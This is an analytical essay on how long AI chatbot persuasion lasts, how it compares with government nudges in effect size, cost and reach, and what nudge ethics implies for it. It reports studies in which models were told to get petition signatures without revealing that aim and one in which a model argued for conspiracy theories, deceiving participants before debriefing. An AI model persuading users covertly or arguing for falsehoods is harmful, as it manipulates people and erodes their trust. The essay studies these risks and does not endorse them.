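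The longest follow-up took place in September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues invited back everyone whom AI or skilled people had tried to persuade in their contest, along with the control group. In the three experiments on policy, 2,782 people rated their issues again, typically ten months after the conversation. AI's effect on these people's ratings had fallen from 12.9 points at the time of the conversation to 1.9 points (95 percent interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9). AI's lead over the human persuaders was down to 1.5 points but still statistically significant.

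The intervals overlap too much to conclude that AI's effects fade more slowly than people's. AI may have kept anywhere from 3 to 26 percent of its effect, and people anything up to 26 percent of theirs. Hackenburg and colleagues also found no sign that AI's effects fade faster. They had some reason to expect faster fading, because long, rapid messages leave little time to think of objections, and opinions formed with less thought tend to last less well.

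### Who comes back

A follow-up survey covers only the people who agree to answer it. If those who kept their new opinion are more willing to answer, the survey will overstate how much of the effect lasted.

About 69 percent of the participants in the three policy experiments returned for the follow-up. Their opinions had moved about as far in the original conversation as those of participants in general, so they were not unusually persuadable. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that people who had talked with AI were as likely to return as those who had talked with a person, and AI remained ahead after they adjusted for the missing participants. Even if everyone who did not return had reverted completely to their old opinion, the average effect across all participants would still be about 1.3 points. Hackenburg and colleagues did not preregister this follow-up, which is another reason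 for caution, but they analysed it with the models they had preregistered for the main experiments.

Costello and colleagues lost fewer participants (14 percent). When they assumed that all of these people had returned to their original belief, the effect was still 12.7 points (9.5 to 15.9), so missing participants can't explain why the conspiracy results lasted.

### What "durable" can mean

Researchers use the word *durable* for quite different results. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues used it for a shift in opinion that had shrunk by about 60 percent in a month, while Costello and colleagues used it for a change in belief that had not measurably reversed after two months. Both later effects were statistically distinguishable from zero, but in a large sample even a small effect can meet that standard. The 1.9 points left after ten months also meet it, though few people would call an effect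 durable after six sevenths of it had disappeared.

The British policy results suggest that opinions move back quickly at first and then more slowly. If an effect shrinks to 40 percent of its size in one month and continues at the same rate, it halves about every three weeks. After ten months, a 12.9-point effect would be down to about a thousandth of a point:

12.9 × 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

The measured effect was 1.9 points, and the lower bound of its interval, 0.4, is still above zero, so a small part of the change seems to last much longer than the rest. This comparison is rough because the 2026 experiments used mostly newer models and different issues.

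The long follow-up also helps with the doubt that people may have given the immediate answers they thought the researchers wanted. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain this way. Their argument is reasonable for the 1.9 points that remained, but it applies less to the 11 points that disappeared, which could have been real changes of opinion that wore off or partly politeness towards the experimenters.

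Changes in conspiracy beliefs lasted longer than changes in policy opinions. In the conspiracy experiment, at least three quarters of the effect remained after two months, even under the harsh assumption about participants missing from the follow-up. More than half of the effect on policy opinions had faded after one month. The difference is too large to put down to chance.

Changes in conspiracy beliefs may last longer than changes in political opinions because conspiracy theories make factual claims. Someone who learns that a photograph was misdated has a reason to doubt the theory that will be just as good in two months. An opinion about taxes or immigration depends more on how a person weighs competing considerations, and news and conversation keep supplying arguments for the other side. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the experiments differed in other ways. For example,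 the conspiracy experiment included only believers, and the model argued against evidence that each of them had chosen. Nobody has published a ten-month follow-up on conspiracy beliefs either, so those changes may also fade later.

It is unknown whether a false belief lasts as long after a model has argued *for* it. Researchers could find out only by leaving people misinformed, which they have good ethical reason not to do. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that participants who had heard a model make the case for a conspiracy theory learned immediately after the final questions that it had deceived them. A second conversation then corrected the model's false claims.

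### Signing petitions

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether a conversation can also change what people do. They ran two preregistered experiments with 14,779 British adults, using real petitions on subjects such as facial recognition, the treatment of breeding pigs and the voting system. Participants talked for about seven minutes with a model instructed to get them to sign one petition without revealing this aim, while a control group discussed a neutral topic such as recycling.

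Signing a petition took more effort than ticking a box in a survey. Participants had to enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation behind it, and submit the form. They could stop at any point, and Hackenburg and colleagues counted only those who finished.

In the first experiment, the conversation raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points. In the second, it raised the share by 19.7 points, with two of the four models and most of the instructions being new. Hackenburg and colleagues found that these effects were in many cases similar to or larger than those in earlier petition experiments, including some with face-to-face canvassing.

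Effects on other behaviour were smaller. In the first experiment, participants could give part of a bonus payment to the organisation, and those who had talked with the persuasive model gave 8 pence more on average. They could also raise money for it by clicking up to 100 times. The conversation added 2.3 clicks, but this effect was not significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty. The model had more influence on a choice that took almost no effort. At the end, participants could redirect the money raised to another charity, and the conversation increased the share who left it with the original organisation by 11.3 percentage points.

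### Opinions and actions respond to different conversations

Across versions of the conversation, the effect on support for the petition was only weakly correlated with the effect on signing it. The correlation was r = 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment (five models with three kinds of instruction each) and 0.18 across the eight kinds of instruction in the second. If people had signed because the model changed their opinion of the petition, the versions that changed opinions most should also have produced the most signatures.

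With so few versions to compare, the usual 95 percent intervals run from about −0.5 to 0.5 for the first correlation and from −0.6 to 0.8 for the second. Neither is distinguishable from zero, but a fairly strong relationship is also possible in both cases. The correlations also compare versions of the conversation, not individuals, so a person's opinion may still affect whether that person signs. Given these correlations, ranking models or techniques by how far they shift opinion may be a poor guide to which ones get people to act.

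The results on information make this more convincing. In the 2025 experiments, an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best for changing opinions on policy. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues used the same instruction, and in their first experiment it raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random selection of other instructions. But it raised signing by 12 percentage points, about the same as the 13 points for the other instructions.

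In the second experiment, facts about the issue were again among the best ways to change opinions, but they had the smallest effect on signing, 16.2 points. These instructions did better:

- Getting the person to plan when, where and how to act raised signing by 21.2 points.
- Leading the person from general agreement to more and more specific promises raised it by 20.6 points.
- Letting the model choose freely among all the techniques, which also included appeals to emotion and to the regret of not acting, raised it by 23.7 points.

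Participants' reports of how much they learned followed the same pattern. Opinions changed more in versions of the conversation where participants reported learning more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. The correlations between reported learning and signing were −0.15 and −0.16.

All eight instructions in the second experiment raised petition signing by at least 16 points, so the choice of technique mattered less than whether people had the conversation. Technique mattered far more for opinions, where the weakest instruction raised support for the petition by 0.02 standard deviations and the strongest by 0.25.

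Differences in who responded may partly explain this. In exploratory analyses, opinions changed mostly among people who had not already supported the petition, while the effect on signing was concentrated among people who had. Someone who already thinks farms treat pigs badly has little room to change their opinion, but may never have seen the petition or got round to signing one. A few minutes of encouragement can get that person to sign without changing their mind. Political scientists call this *mobilisation*, as opposed to persuasion. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues checked whether the pattern arose simply because supporters were already near the top of the opinion scale, and concluded that it did not.

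The election experiments fit one half of this pattern, since the models had only a slight effect on people who already favoured the candidate being promoted. The petition results suggest that supporters may still be the people most likely to act after a conversation. A campaign that measured only candidate ratings might miss such an effect and conclude that talking to its own supporters was a waste of time.

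The gap between opinion and action makes it hard to predict behaviour from shifts on an opinion scale. A model might shift opinion by 12 points and prompt very little action, or prompt a good deal of action while barely changing opinions. In the second petition experiment, average support for the petitions rose by 0.15 standard deviations, less than Cohen's threshold for a small effect, while signing rose by 19.7 percentage points.

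### Giving to charity

The last of the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with professional fundraisers at persuading people to donate to Save the Children. The 18 fundraisers came from AppcoUK, which had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked for about ten minutes with a fundraiser, with Claude Opus 4.6, or with a model that discussed a neutral topic. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

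AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, or 21.3 percent of the bonus (95 percent interval 16.6 to 26.0). The canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6). Compared with the canvassers, AI persuaded 6 more people in a hundred to give something, and those who gave donated 13 pence more on average.

Claude had instructions to use concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves. This is different from arguing that child poverty is a serious problem, which most people already believe. Participants also rated the AI above the canvassers on all 14 questions about the conversation, including whether it had helped them plan what to do. Because the AI led on every question, the ratings may mostly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced, so we can't tell from them what made the difference.

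About four and a half months later, the same participants received another £1 bonus and the same choice. By then, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations. People who had talked with AI gave 1.4 pence more than those who had talked with a canvasser. The interval, from −2.2 to 5.0 pence, excludes anything close to the original lead of 14.7 pence.

The charity loses less from this fading than a political campaigner loses when an opinion fades. Save the Children keeps the first 21 pence whatever the donor thinks in the autumn, and a signature stays on a petition. A persuader who wants a single act needs the effect to last only until the person acts, which includes voting if the conversation takes place close enough to the election. Fading within months is a much greater obstacle for anyone who wants a person to keep doing something.

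### Costly, repeated and private behaviour

Participants in these experiments gave up very little. They signed a form or gave away part of a bonus they had just received. They were paid to attend the session and could act as soon as the conversation ended. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues say that higher-stakes behaviours still need testing, and name vaccination, dieting and news consumption. The donation researchers add making large or regular donations and choosing a candidate in a real election.

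These actions differ from signing a petition in ways that could weaken the effect. Vaccination requires people to make an appointment and accept a small risk, days or weeks after any conversation. A change of diet has to last through hundreds of meals, most of them after the first month, by which time policy opinions had already lost more than half of their shift. Diet is also harder to observe. Researchers can count signatures, but they usually rely on people to report what they eat at home. In election experiments, researchers can ask people whom they intend to vote for or did vote for, but they can't check the answers because the ballot is secret.

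Repeated conversations could keep the effects from fading. Almost everything known about durability comes from people who discussed an issue with a persuader once, but many people use chatbots every week. Hackenburg and colleagues want future studies to test whether further conversations sustain an effect or add to it. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset built to study how influence develops over time, covers people who discussed climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation with the same model over four weeks, keeping to one topic throughout. If each new conversation renews a change in opinion before it fades, a regular user's opinion could stay close to the immediate shift of 10 points or more. But regular users also have more chances to catch a model arguing for something false, and in the quiz experiment with Claude, people who caught it doing this became less willing to follow its advice.

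## Can the two sets of effects be compared?

The effects of nudges and conversations can be compared, but only roughly. On a common scale, the immediate effect of a conversation with a language model is several times that of the average nudge, but smaller than that of the strongest defaults. Ten months later, the conversation's remaining effect is about the size of the average nudge's.

### A common scale

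Cohen's d puts the results in one unit, but most of the conversions need an assumption. For yes-or-no actions, the figures below use the logistic curve from the first section, with its standard deviation of 1.81. For opinions, the assumed standard deviation is 25 points on the 100-point scale. For petitions, the assumed share of people who would have signed anyway is 17.2 percent, the base rate in the government nudge trials.

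| Influence | Effect | Assumed standard deviation | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average nudge, government trials | 1.4 pp, from 17.2% | 1.81 (logistic) | 0.05 |
| Average default, opt-out against opt-in | about 27 pp for yes-or-no choices | none, since the meta-analysis gives d | 0.68 |
| Automatic enrolment at Madrian and Shea's firm | about 70 pp, from 20% | 1.81 (logistic) | 2.0 |
| AI conversation: opinion, immediately | 12.9 points | 25 points | 0.52 |
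| AI conversation: opinion, typically ten months later | 1.9 points | 25 points | 0.08 |
| AI conversation: signing a petition | 19.7 pp, from an assumed 17.2% | 1.81 (logistic) | 0.57 |

Different assumptions would change these figures considerably. If opinions had a standard deviation of 35 points, the immediate effect would be 0.37 and the later one 0.05. The petition effect would be 1.0 if only 5 percent of people would have signed anyway, and 0.44 if 40 percent would have. The average nudge effect rises to 0.15 if analysts convert each trial before averaging. The immediate effect of a conversation on opinion is therefore between two and a half and ten times the average nudge effect.

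The choice of nudge average matters at least as much. Using the uncorrected average of 0.43 from published studies would make nudges and conversations look about equally strong.

### Unequal conditions

The nudge trials measured behavior, while most persuasion experiments measured opinions. A reminder to rejoin a savings plan isn't meant to change anyone's opinion of saving, so its effect on an opinion scale would probably be close to zero. The petition experiments also showed that opinion shifts are a poor guide to action. The closest comparison is therefore between signing a petition after a conversation, where the effect was 19.7 points, and acting on a government message, where it was 1.4. These tasks still differ, since the petition form was a click away, whereas one city in the trials collected by DellaVigna and Linos sent postcards encouraging people to fix up their homes to meet the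 building code.

People also gave the two kinds of influence very different amounts of attention. A nudge unit counts everyone it writes to, including those who throw the letter away unopened. If, hypothetically, only one recipient in five read the letter, an average effect of 1.4 points would mean 7 points among readers. In the persuasion experiments, researchers paid people to take part, and typical conversations lasted 7 to 14 minutes. In the later of the two 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, the model wrote 757 words in the median chat. This difference in attention may explain much of the gap between 1.4 and 19.7.

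The participants also differed. The government trials covered millions of residents who had not signed up, while survey panels consist of volunteers. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared chats with panel members to those with people who had responded to an ad on Meta's platforms. The panel members seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage.

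Persuasion researchers also had more freedom to design a strong intervention. Nudge-unit staff told DellaVigna and Linos that institutional constraints had kept their trials from the ideal design, and they reported a larger gap than academics did for their own trials. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models the instructions that had worked best in earlier research, and had them argue issues that the debaters had chosen because they expected to be persuasive on them. The AI figures are therefore closer to best practice than the nudge average, which reflects ordinary practice.

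The timing of measurement also favours the conversations. Government agencies often waited weeks or months to see whether people acted, but most persuasion researchers measured opinions within minutes of the conversation. In the first experiment by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, a chat raised support for lower college fees for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points immediately afterwards and about 5 points five weeks later.

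Selective publication matters less here, since the government collection is complete and the main AI experiments were preregistered.

### Why facts work in a conversation and not in a letter

Information nudges have an average effect of about zero once analysts correct for publication bias, yet language models change opinions most when they fill a conversation with facts. Several differences between the two could explain this.

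One possible explanation is quantity. A letter comparing a household's energy use with its neighbours' contains one main fact. In the contest with skilled persuaders, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or about 12 when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to human speed and length. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. But quantity can't be the whole explanation, because a single 200-word message also moved opinion in the 2025 British experiments, and many letters are that long. Nor can the model's ability to answer objections explain that message's effect, since there was no dialogue.

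The outcome measured probably matters more. Researchers usually judge an information nudge by what people do. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, facts changed opinions more than they changed actions. An energy letter might likewise convince people that they use too much energy without getting them to turn down the heating.

Even so, the fact-based conversations raised signing by 16.2 points. The model had instructions to get a signature, and the form came immediately afterwards. The participants had also just spent several minutes on the subject, whereas people may throw a letter away unread. A trial could separate these explanations by giving the same 200 words to paid readers and to people who hadn't asked for them, then recording opinions and actions in each group.

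### If AI persuasion shrank as nudges did

The average nudge in the government trials had about one sixth of the effect reported in journals. If the petition effect shrank by the same proportion outside experiments, it would be about 3 percentage points:

19.7 × (1.4 / 8.7) ≈ 3.2

This is an illustration, not a forecast, because there is no reason why AI persuasion should shrink by exactly as much as nudges did.

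Preregistration is a reason to expect a smaller reduction. Selective publication probably explains most of the gap between journals and government, and it affects the AI experiments much less. If AI persuasion shrank only as much as nudges did from the corrected journal average of 3.9 points, the petition effect would be about 7 points:

19.7 × (1.4 / 3.9) ≈ 7.1

Persuasion by a language model requires voluntary attention, which is a reason to expect a larger ratio than the one for nudges. A letter arrives whether or not anyone wants it, in academic and government trials alike, so the nudge ratio doesn't account for people who would never start a conversation with a model.

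Experts also expect persuasion to weaken outside surveys. Chen, Kalla and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect in a survey experiment would remain in YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip. The median answer was 14 percent, and the guesses ranged from 1 to 60 percent. The median is close to one sixth, but it is a guess about videos that play automatically, so it is weak evidence about conversations that people have to choose to start.

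### Counting the people who never reply

A simple model separates how persuasive something is from how many people it influences:

population effect = people reached × share who engage × effect on those who engage × share that lasts

Suppose that an agency sends a letter to a million people. The 1.4-point average already includes those who ignored their letters, so the share who engage is 1. For a single act, such as paying a bill, the share that lasts is also 1, since a paid bill stays paid:

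1,000,000 × 1 × 0.014 × 1 = 14,000 extra people who act

For a chatbot, the share who engage can be tiny. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, texted voters it had identified as undecided and offered them a virtual assistant that would answer questions. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), the group said that more than 1.1 million people received the texts and over 10,000 replied, which is about 0.9 percent. If a million people received such a text, and everyone who replied was influenced as strongly as the participants in the petition experiment, the result would be:

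1,000,000 × 0.009 × 0.197 × 1 ≈ 1,800 extra people who act

With the reduced effect of 3.2 points, the figure would be about 290. With the full effect, about 7 percent of people would have to engage with the chatbot for it to match the average government letter.

Campaign letters may raise turnout less than government ones. Vote Forward's *Wisconsin Supreme Court 2023* reports that one version of its letters raised turnout by 0.6 percentage points, while the other version's effect of 0.1 points was too small to interpret. At 0.6 points, a million letters would produce 6,000 extra voters, still more than three times the chatbot's 1,800 acts. The comparison also favors the chatbot, because signing a petition at the end of a survey takes less effort than voting.

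However, a text can work without a reply. Sweeney and Visnaw's *Efficacy of Text Messaging in Activating Hard-to-Reach Voters* reports that 5 percent of inactive Ohio voters who received a single text updated their registration, compared with 4 percent of those who received none. The Wisconsin texts may therefore have influenced some of the 99 percent who never replied, but as ordinary reminders rather than as conversations.

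Replies are also a loose measure of engagement. In NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, Marty Santalucia, a partner at the texting firm Vector Political, says that 5 to 10 percent of people respond and that 10 to 20 percent of those go on to exchange ten or more texts. That is 0.5 to 2 percent of everyone contacted. The firm had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about 1 percent. The firm sells the service, so it has no obvious reason to understate these figures.

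In this model, reach can easily outweigh persuasiveness because reach varies more. Tappin (2025) points out in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. The AI evidence fits this pattern, since the best models were about one and a half times as persuasive as elite debaters, but the share of people who engage can fall from nearly everyone in a paid experiment to one in a hundred in a campaign.

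### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen, Kalla and colleagues spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements to recruit people for chats, which led to 55 conversations in which the person typed at least one message. Including about 5 cents of computing, each conversation cost $3.68. They assumed these conversations would have the lasting effect seen in their survey, about 5 percentage points. At that rate, persuading one voter would take 20 conversations and cost $74.

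Offering people $1 to chat reduced the cost to $53 per persuaded voter. But only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw that offer, or 0.9 percent, typed two or more messages. That is about the same as the reply rate in Wisconsin, despite the payment. Recruiting through the survey company Prolific was cheapest, at $48 per persuaded voter, but the company had only about 110,000 active users in the United States.

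Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated that video advertisements cost $100 per persuaded voter, more than their estimate for chatbots. The gap exists only because they assumed that videos would have just 1 percent of their survey effect in the real world, the lowest guess from any of their experts, and that chatbots would have all of theirs. They acknowledge both assumptions.

The ranking reverses if videos keep the 14 percent that the median expert expected. A video that raises support by 5 points in a survey would then raise it by 0.7 points in the field. At 5 cents a view, that is about $7 per persuaded voter:

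0.05 / (0.05 × 0.14) ≈ 7

If the chatbot's effect also shrank to 14 percent, the cheaper Meta campaign would cost nearly $380 per persuaded voter. The estimates depend mostly on how much persuasion each method loses outside a survey, which the researchers had to guess, so they don't show that chatbots are a cheaper way to win votes.

Newer models are more persuasive than campaign videos, which earlier models only matched. They could cut the chatbot's cost per persuaded voter by about a third, but they would not get more people to click on the advertisement. Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated that showing the $1 offer to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, or roughly one vote for every 2,300 people who saw it.

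A growing number of midterm campaigns are using chatbots to text voters anyway, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). But counts of replies and conversations don't measure how many votes changed. Taylor won in Wisconsin by a wide margin, but nobody can tell whether the chatbot contributed without a comparable group of voters who received no texts. Most research does use controlled experiments, but these mainly measure short-term changes in attitude, as Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) observe in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*.

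### Assistants people already use

A campaign has to find people and get them to talk, but users of a popular assistant already start conversations themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, including about politics. According to recent surveys cited in Stanford University's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, 10 to 15 percent of Americans use chatbots to learn about elections.

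Suppose that 10 percent of a million people ask an assistant about an issue, and that it tries to get them to sign a petition as effectively as the models in the experiment:

1,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.197 × 1 = 19,700 extra people who act

That is more than the letter's 14,000. With the reduced effect of 3.2 points, the figure would be 3,200. Both figures for the assistant apply only if someone has instructed it to persuade its users, which is not how assistants normally work.

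For opinions, it matters how much of the shift lasts. If 0.9 percent of the people a campaign texts talk to its chatbot once, and 1.9 points of the shift remain after ten months, the average shift across everyone texted is about 0.02 points. If 10 percent of people regularly discuss the issue with an assistant, and each conversation renews the full 12.9-point shift, the average is about 1.3 points. If the shift instead fades as it did after a single conversation, the average is 0.19 points. Researchers don't yet know which of these estimates is closer to the truth.

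Rival campaigns can also use chatbots against each other, so their effects partly cancel out. An assistant that leans one way pushes all its users in the same direction, and it doesn't need to be very persuasive to matter. A lasting shift of 1 point among 10 percent of the population would move average opinion by 0.1 points, about five times the campaign chatbot's effect.

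## Does the ethics of nudging depend on influence being mild?

The ethics of nudging requires influence to be mild only in the sense that people can decline a nudge with little effort. A nudge can meet this requirement even if many people go along with it. Some philosophers nonetheless treat the small effects of nudges as evidence that people can easily decline them. By similar reasoning, the large effects of conversations with language models might suggest that people can't easily decline that influence.

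### The conditions defenders set

Thaler and Sunstein set three conditions for nudges. People must be able to easily choose otherwise, the government must be able to defend the nudge in public, and a paternalistic nudge must make people better off by their own judgment.

It matters that nudges are easy to avoid because people want different things. Some would rather eat cake than fruit even when they know the risks, so a canteen that puts the fruit first steers them away from what they want. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff point out that almost any nudge will do this to someone. The usual reply is that those people can easily take the cake anyway. But Saghai (2013) notes in *Salvaging the concept of nudge* that Thaler and Sunstein admit they have no clear definition of "easily avoided".

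The condition about public defence comes from the philosopher John Rawls. De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, observe that a government can meet this condition without telling anyone anything, because it only has to be able and willing to defend the policy. Sunstein later asked for more, writing that nudges "should be visible, scrutinized, and monitored", if possible before they take effect.

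The condition about benefit is hard to apply. Sunstein (2017) asks whether it refers to people's actual judgements or to those they would make with full information and no bias. The economist Robert Sugden accepts that the condition can apply to people with self-control problems, such as a smoker who wants to stop, but thinks these cases are few. In other cases, officials have to rely on people's supposed "latent preferences", which Sugden calls "straightforwardly paternalistic". Sunstein disagrees with Sugden's view.

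Defenders, including Sunstein in *The Ethics of Nudging* (2015), also argue that some choice architecture is unavoidable. In *The ethics of nudging* (2020), Schmidt and Engelen agree that it often is, but think that arranging choices deliberately raises worries about manipulation and abuse of power that an accidental arrangement doesn't.

None of the three conditions limits how many people a nudge may influence. A default that enrols 70 more of every 100 employees can meet all three, and a hidden message can fail all three even if it influences only one viewer in a thousand.

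### What critics object to

The best-known critics object mainly to how nudges work, not how well. In *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010), which Collins (2018) quotes at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch distinguish freedom from autonomy. They use "freedom" narrowly to mean the options a person has, and "autonomy" to mean the control people have over their own evaluations and deliberation. An employer who offers a voluntary pension plan gives employees a new option. If the employer sets a default because employees tend to stay with whatever they have, the employees' options barely change, but their actions partly reflect the employer's tactics.

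Hausman and Welch imagine that subliminal messages work very well and that a government flashes "Brush your teeth!" on television too briefly for viewers to notice. They think this may threaten liberty more than punishing drivers who don't wear seat belts. The driver dislikes the law but knows about it and decides to buckle up, whereas the viewer never gets to consider the message. A fine can change behaviour just as much, so effectiveness alone can't explain why the message seems worse.

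They do not object to every nudge. A cooling-off period before a purchase gives people time to think without pushing them towards either choice. They are also less troubled by cases like the school cafeteria, where the position of the food would affect some students' choices however the staff arranged it. But they want governments to tell people about efforts to shape their choices, even if the nudges then work less well.

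*The Ethics of Nudge* (Bovens, 2008) also stresses openness, because the mechanisms behind nudges "typically work better in the dark". For example, people buying a car often add an expensive radio, but would never pay the same price for it the next day. Once someone points this out, they try to be more consistent. Bovens concludes that they had acted on something they don't accept as a reason, so their choice was not fully autonomous.

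Bovens requires that a watchful person be able to recognise each particular nudge and the intention behind it, so a general announcement that the government uses nudges would not satisfy him. In a canteen, for example, a watchful customer must be able to tell that someone put the fruit first so that customers would take it.

Experiments only partly support the idea that nudges need secrecy to work. De Marco and Douglas report that telling people about a nudge has often made no difference to its effect, although the research is limited and may apply only to some types of nudge. Telling people still gives them the chance to object, even if most go along with the nudge.

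Saghai tries to say exactly what "easy to avoid" should mean. Influences vary in how much they control a person. Coercion controls people, and rational persuasion doesn't, because the persuadee willingly accepts the reasons. A nudge, for Saghai, must be "substantially noncontrolling", meaning that people could easily not do what the nudger wants if they didn't want to do it. This requires three things:

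- They can become aware of the pressure.
- They can hold back the urge it produces.
- Nothing in the situation seriously interferes with either ability. Time pressure, stress, tiredness, distraction and deference to authority all can.

Saghai uses the term *behavioural prod* for an influence that fails this test but leaves all the options open. In one experiment, a researcher falsely suggested to participants that they had loved asparagus the first time they tried it. The participants later reported liking it more and being willing to pay more for it. They could still refuse asparagus, but Saghai classes the suggestion as a prod because the researcher misled them about their own tastes and hid the attempt to influence them.

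### The argument from effect size

The evidence on nudges and language models can be combined with these conditions in a four-step argument:

1. Nudges are acceptable only if people can easily resist them.
2. The small effects of nudges show that people can easily resist them.
3. Conversations with language models have large effects.
4. So the ethics of nudging cannot justify persuasion by language models.

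De Marco and Douglas discuss the first step in this strict form but say that most philosophers hold a weaker view. On that view, if people can't easily resist a nudge, that is a strong reason against using it, but other reasons may outweigh it. Saghai goes further and denies that a controlling influence is always wrong. A government may even use coercion to stop people from harming others.

Schmidt and Engelen come close to stating the second step. They write that a new canteen layout that increased apple consumption by 10 percent would count as a success, even though 90 percent of people would resist or ignore it. They conclude that worries about resistibility are unlikely to apply to most nudges, given the usual effect sizes. De Marco and Douglas list several other writers who link a nudge's effectiveness to how hard it is to resist, but aren't convinced by the link.

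The experiments described earlier support the third step. In the British studies, a conversation moved opinion by 12.9 points and raised petition signing by up to 19.7 percentage points. But the average default also has a large effect, so if large effects rule out persuasion by language models, they should rule out many defaults too.

Even if the first three steps are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. If a small effect proves that an influence is easy to resist, a large effect could still have a cause other than the influence being hard to resist, such as a good reason to agree. The argument also needs the claim that a large effect shows an influence is hard to resist.

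### What a small effect shows

A small effect is weak evidence that people can easily resist a nudge, partly because most of those who don't respond may never have resisted anything. Suppose 20 in 100 customers take an apple under the old canteen layout, and a new layout raises that number by 10 percent, to 22. The new layout changed what two people did, and 20 would have taken an apple anyway. The other 78 include people who dislike apples, people who never looked at the display, and people who felt tempted and declined. Only the last group is clear evidence that the nudge was easy to resist, and only if declining took little effort.

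In a more extreme example from De Marco and Douglas, a diner has a stroke while looking at the healthy food and so doesn't take it. Nobody would say that this diner resisted the nudge. Similarly, people who throw away a government letter unopened lower its average effect, but they don't show how easy the letter would have been to ignore once read.

An influence can also have a small average effect while completely controlling a few people. A message that one person in a hundred cannot resist, and that has no effect on anyone else, would have a measured effect of 1 percentage point, less than that of the average government nudge. Saghai judges how easy an influence is to resist by how the average person would respond, and this message would pass that test. But Saghai recognises the problem and holds officials responsible if a policy designed as a nudge for most people predictably has a stronger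 effect on a more vulnerable group.

An influence with a large effect may also be easy to resist. A driving-licence form that registers applicants as organ donors unless they tick a box may add many donors, but anyone who objects can opt out in a second.

To measure how easily people can resist an influence, a researcher needs to know how many of those who don't want the outcome manage to avoid it. The effect size doesn't show this. Suppose 20 employees in a hundred would join a pension plan on their own, and 90 are in it when enrolment is automatic. If only 10 wanted to stay out and all 10 did so without difficulty, the default was easy to resist, even though its effect was 70 points. Now suppose a letter raises the number of people who give to a charity from 17 in a hundred to 19, and the two extra donors wanted to refuse but felt unable to. The letter was hard for them to resist, even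 though its effect was only 2 points.

One experiment with defaults provides some evidence of this kind. Bronchetti and colleagues found in 2013 that sending people's tax refunds into savings by default didn't work when they had already planned to spend the money.

A tick box is not enough, though, if people don't know whether they are enrolled. Germany's automatic enrolment of low-paid workers had almost twice the effect among those who were wrong about this. Workers who think they are not enrolled have no reason to look for the opt-out form.

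It is less clear that people also need to know that someone is trying to influence them. Saghai thinks they must at least be able to notice the pressure. De Marco and Douglas reply with the case of Jacob, an office worker whose employer has secretly put the unhealthy snacks at eye level. Jacob has avoided such food for years, so he looks for something healthier and takes that. He resists easily, with no idea that the snacks' position might affect him or that anyone intended it to. The objection is convincing for people with firm habits, but someone with no settled preference may need to notice the pressure to have any reason to resist it.

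### Futile and dangerous at the same time

Defenders and critics of nudging have both tended to assume that nudges change behaviour easily. Defenders promised large returns from small interventions, and critics feared that governments would exploit flaws in people's reasoning without their knowledge. The small average effect in the government trials suggests that both sides overestimated how much nudges change behaviour. It also makes mass manipulation by letter seem less likely, but it provides little evidence about whether a particular letter is manipulative.

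Some critics also consider nudges too weak, calling them mere "tweaks", while others consider them too strong and say they threaten autonomy. Sunstein (2022), in *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, compares these objections to those the economist Albert Hirschman listed in 1991. Hirschman found that opponents of a reform typically argue that it will achieve nothing, endanger something valuable, or make the original problem worse. Nudges have attracted all three complaints.

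These complaints can both be true if they concern different nudges, such as a weak reminder and a strong default, or different outcomes of the same nudge. The legal scholars Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes argue that automatic enrolment can reduce total saving, and Sunstein also cites them for the worry that nudges may act as mandates in practice. Both problems could arise because employees tend to keep the default, even if they would otherwise have saved more.

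The claim that a canteen layout hardly affects what students eat conflicts with the claim that it takes away their control over what they eat. A critic who makes both claims could resolve the conflict by showing that the layout strongly affects a few vulnerable students. A critic could also object to the attempt itself. *The Political Morality of Nudges in Healthcare* (Gingerich 2015) quotes Hausman and Welch, who object to nudges insofar as they are "attempts to undermine" people's control over their own deliberation. A government that broadcast subliminal messages would disrespect its citizens even if the messages didn't work.

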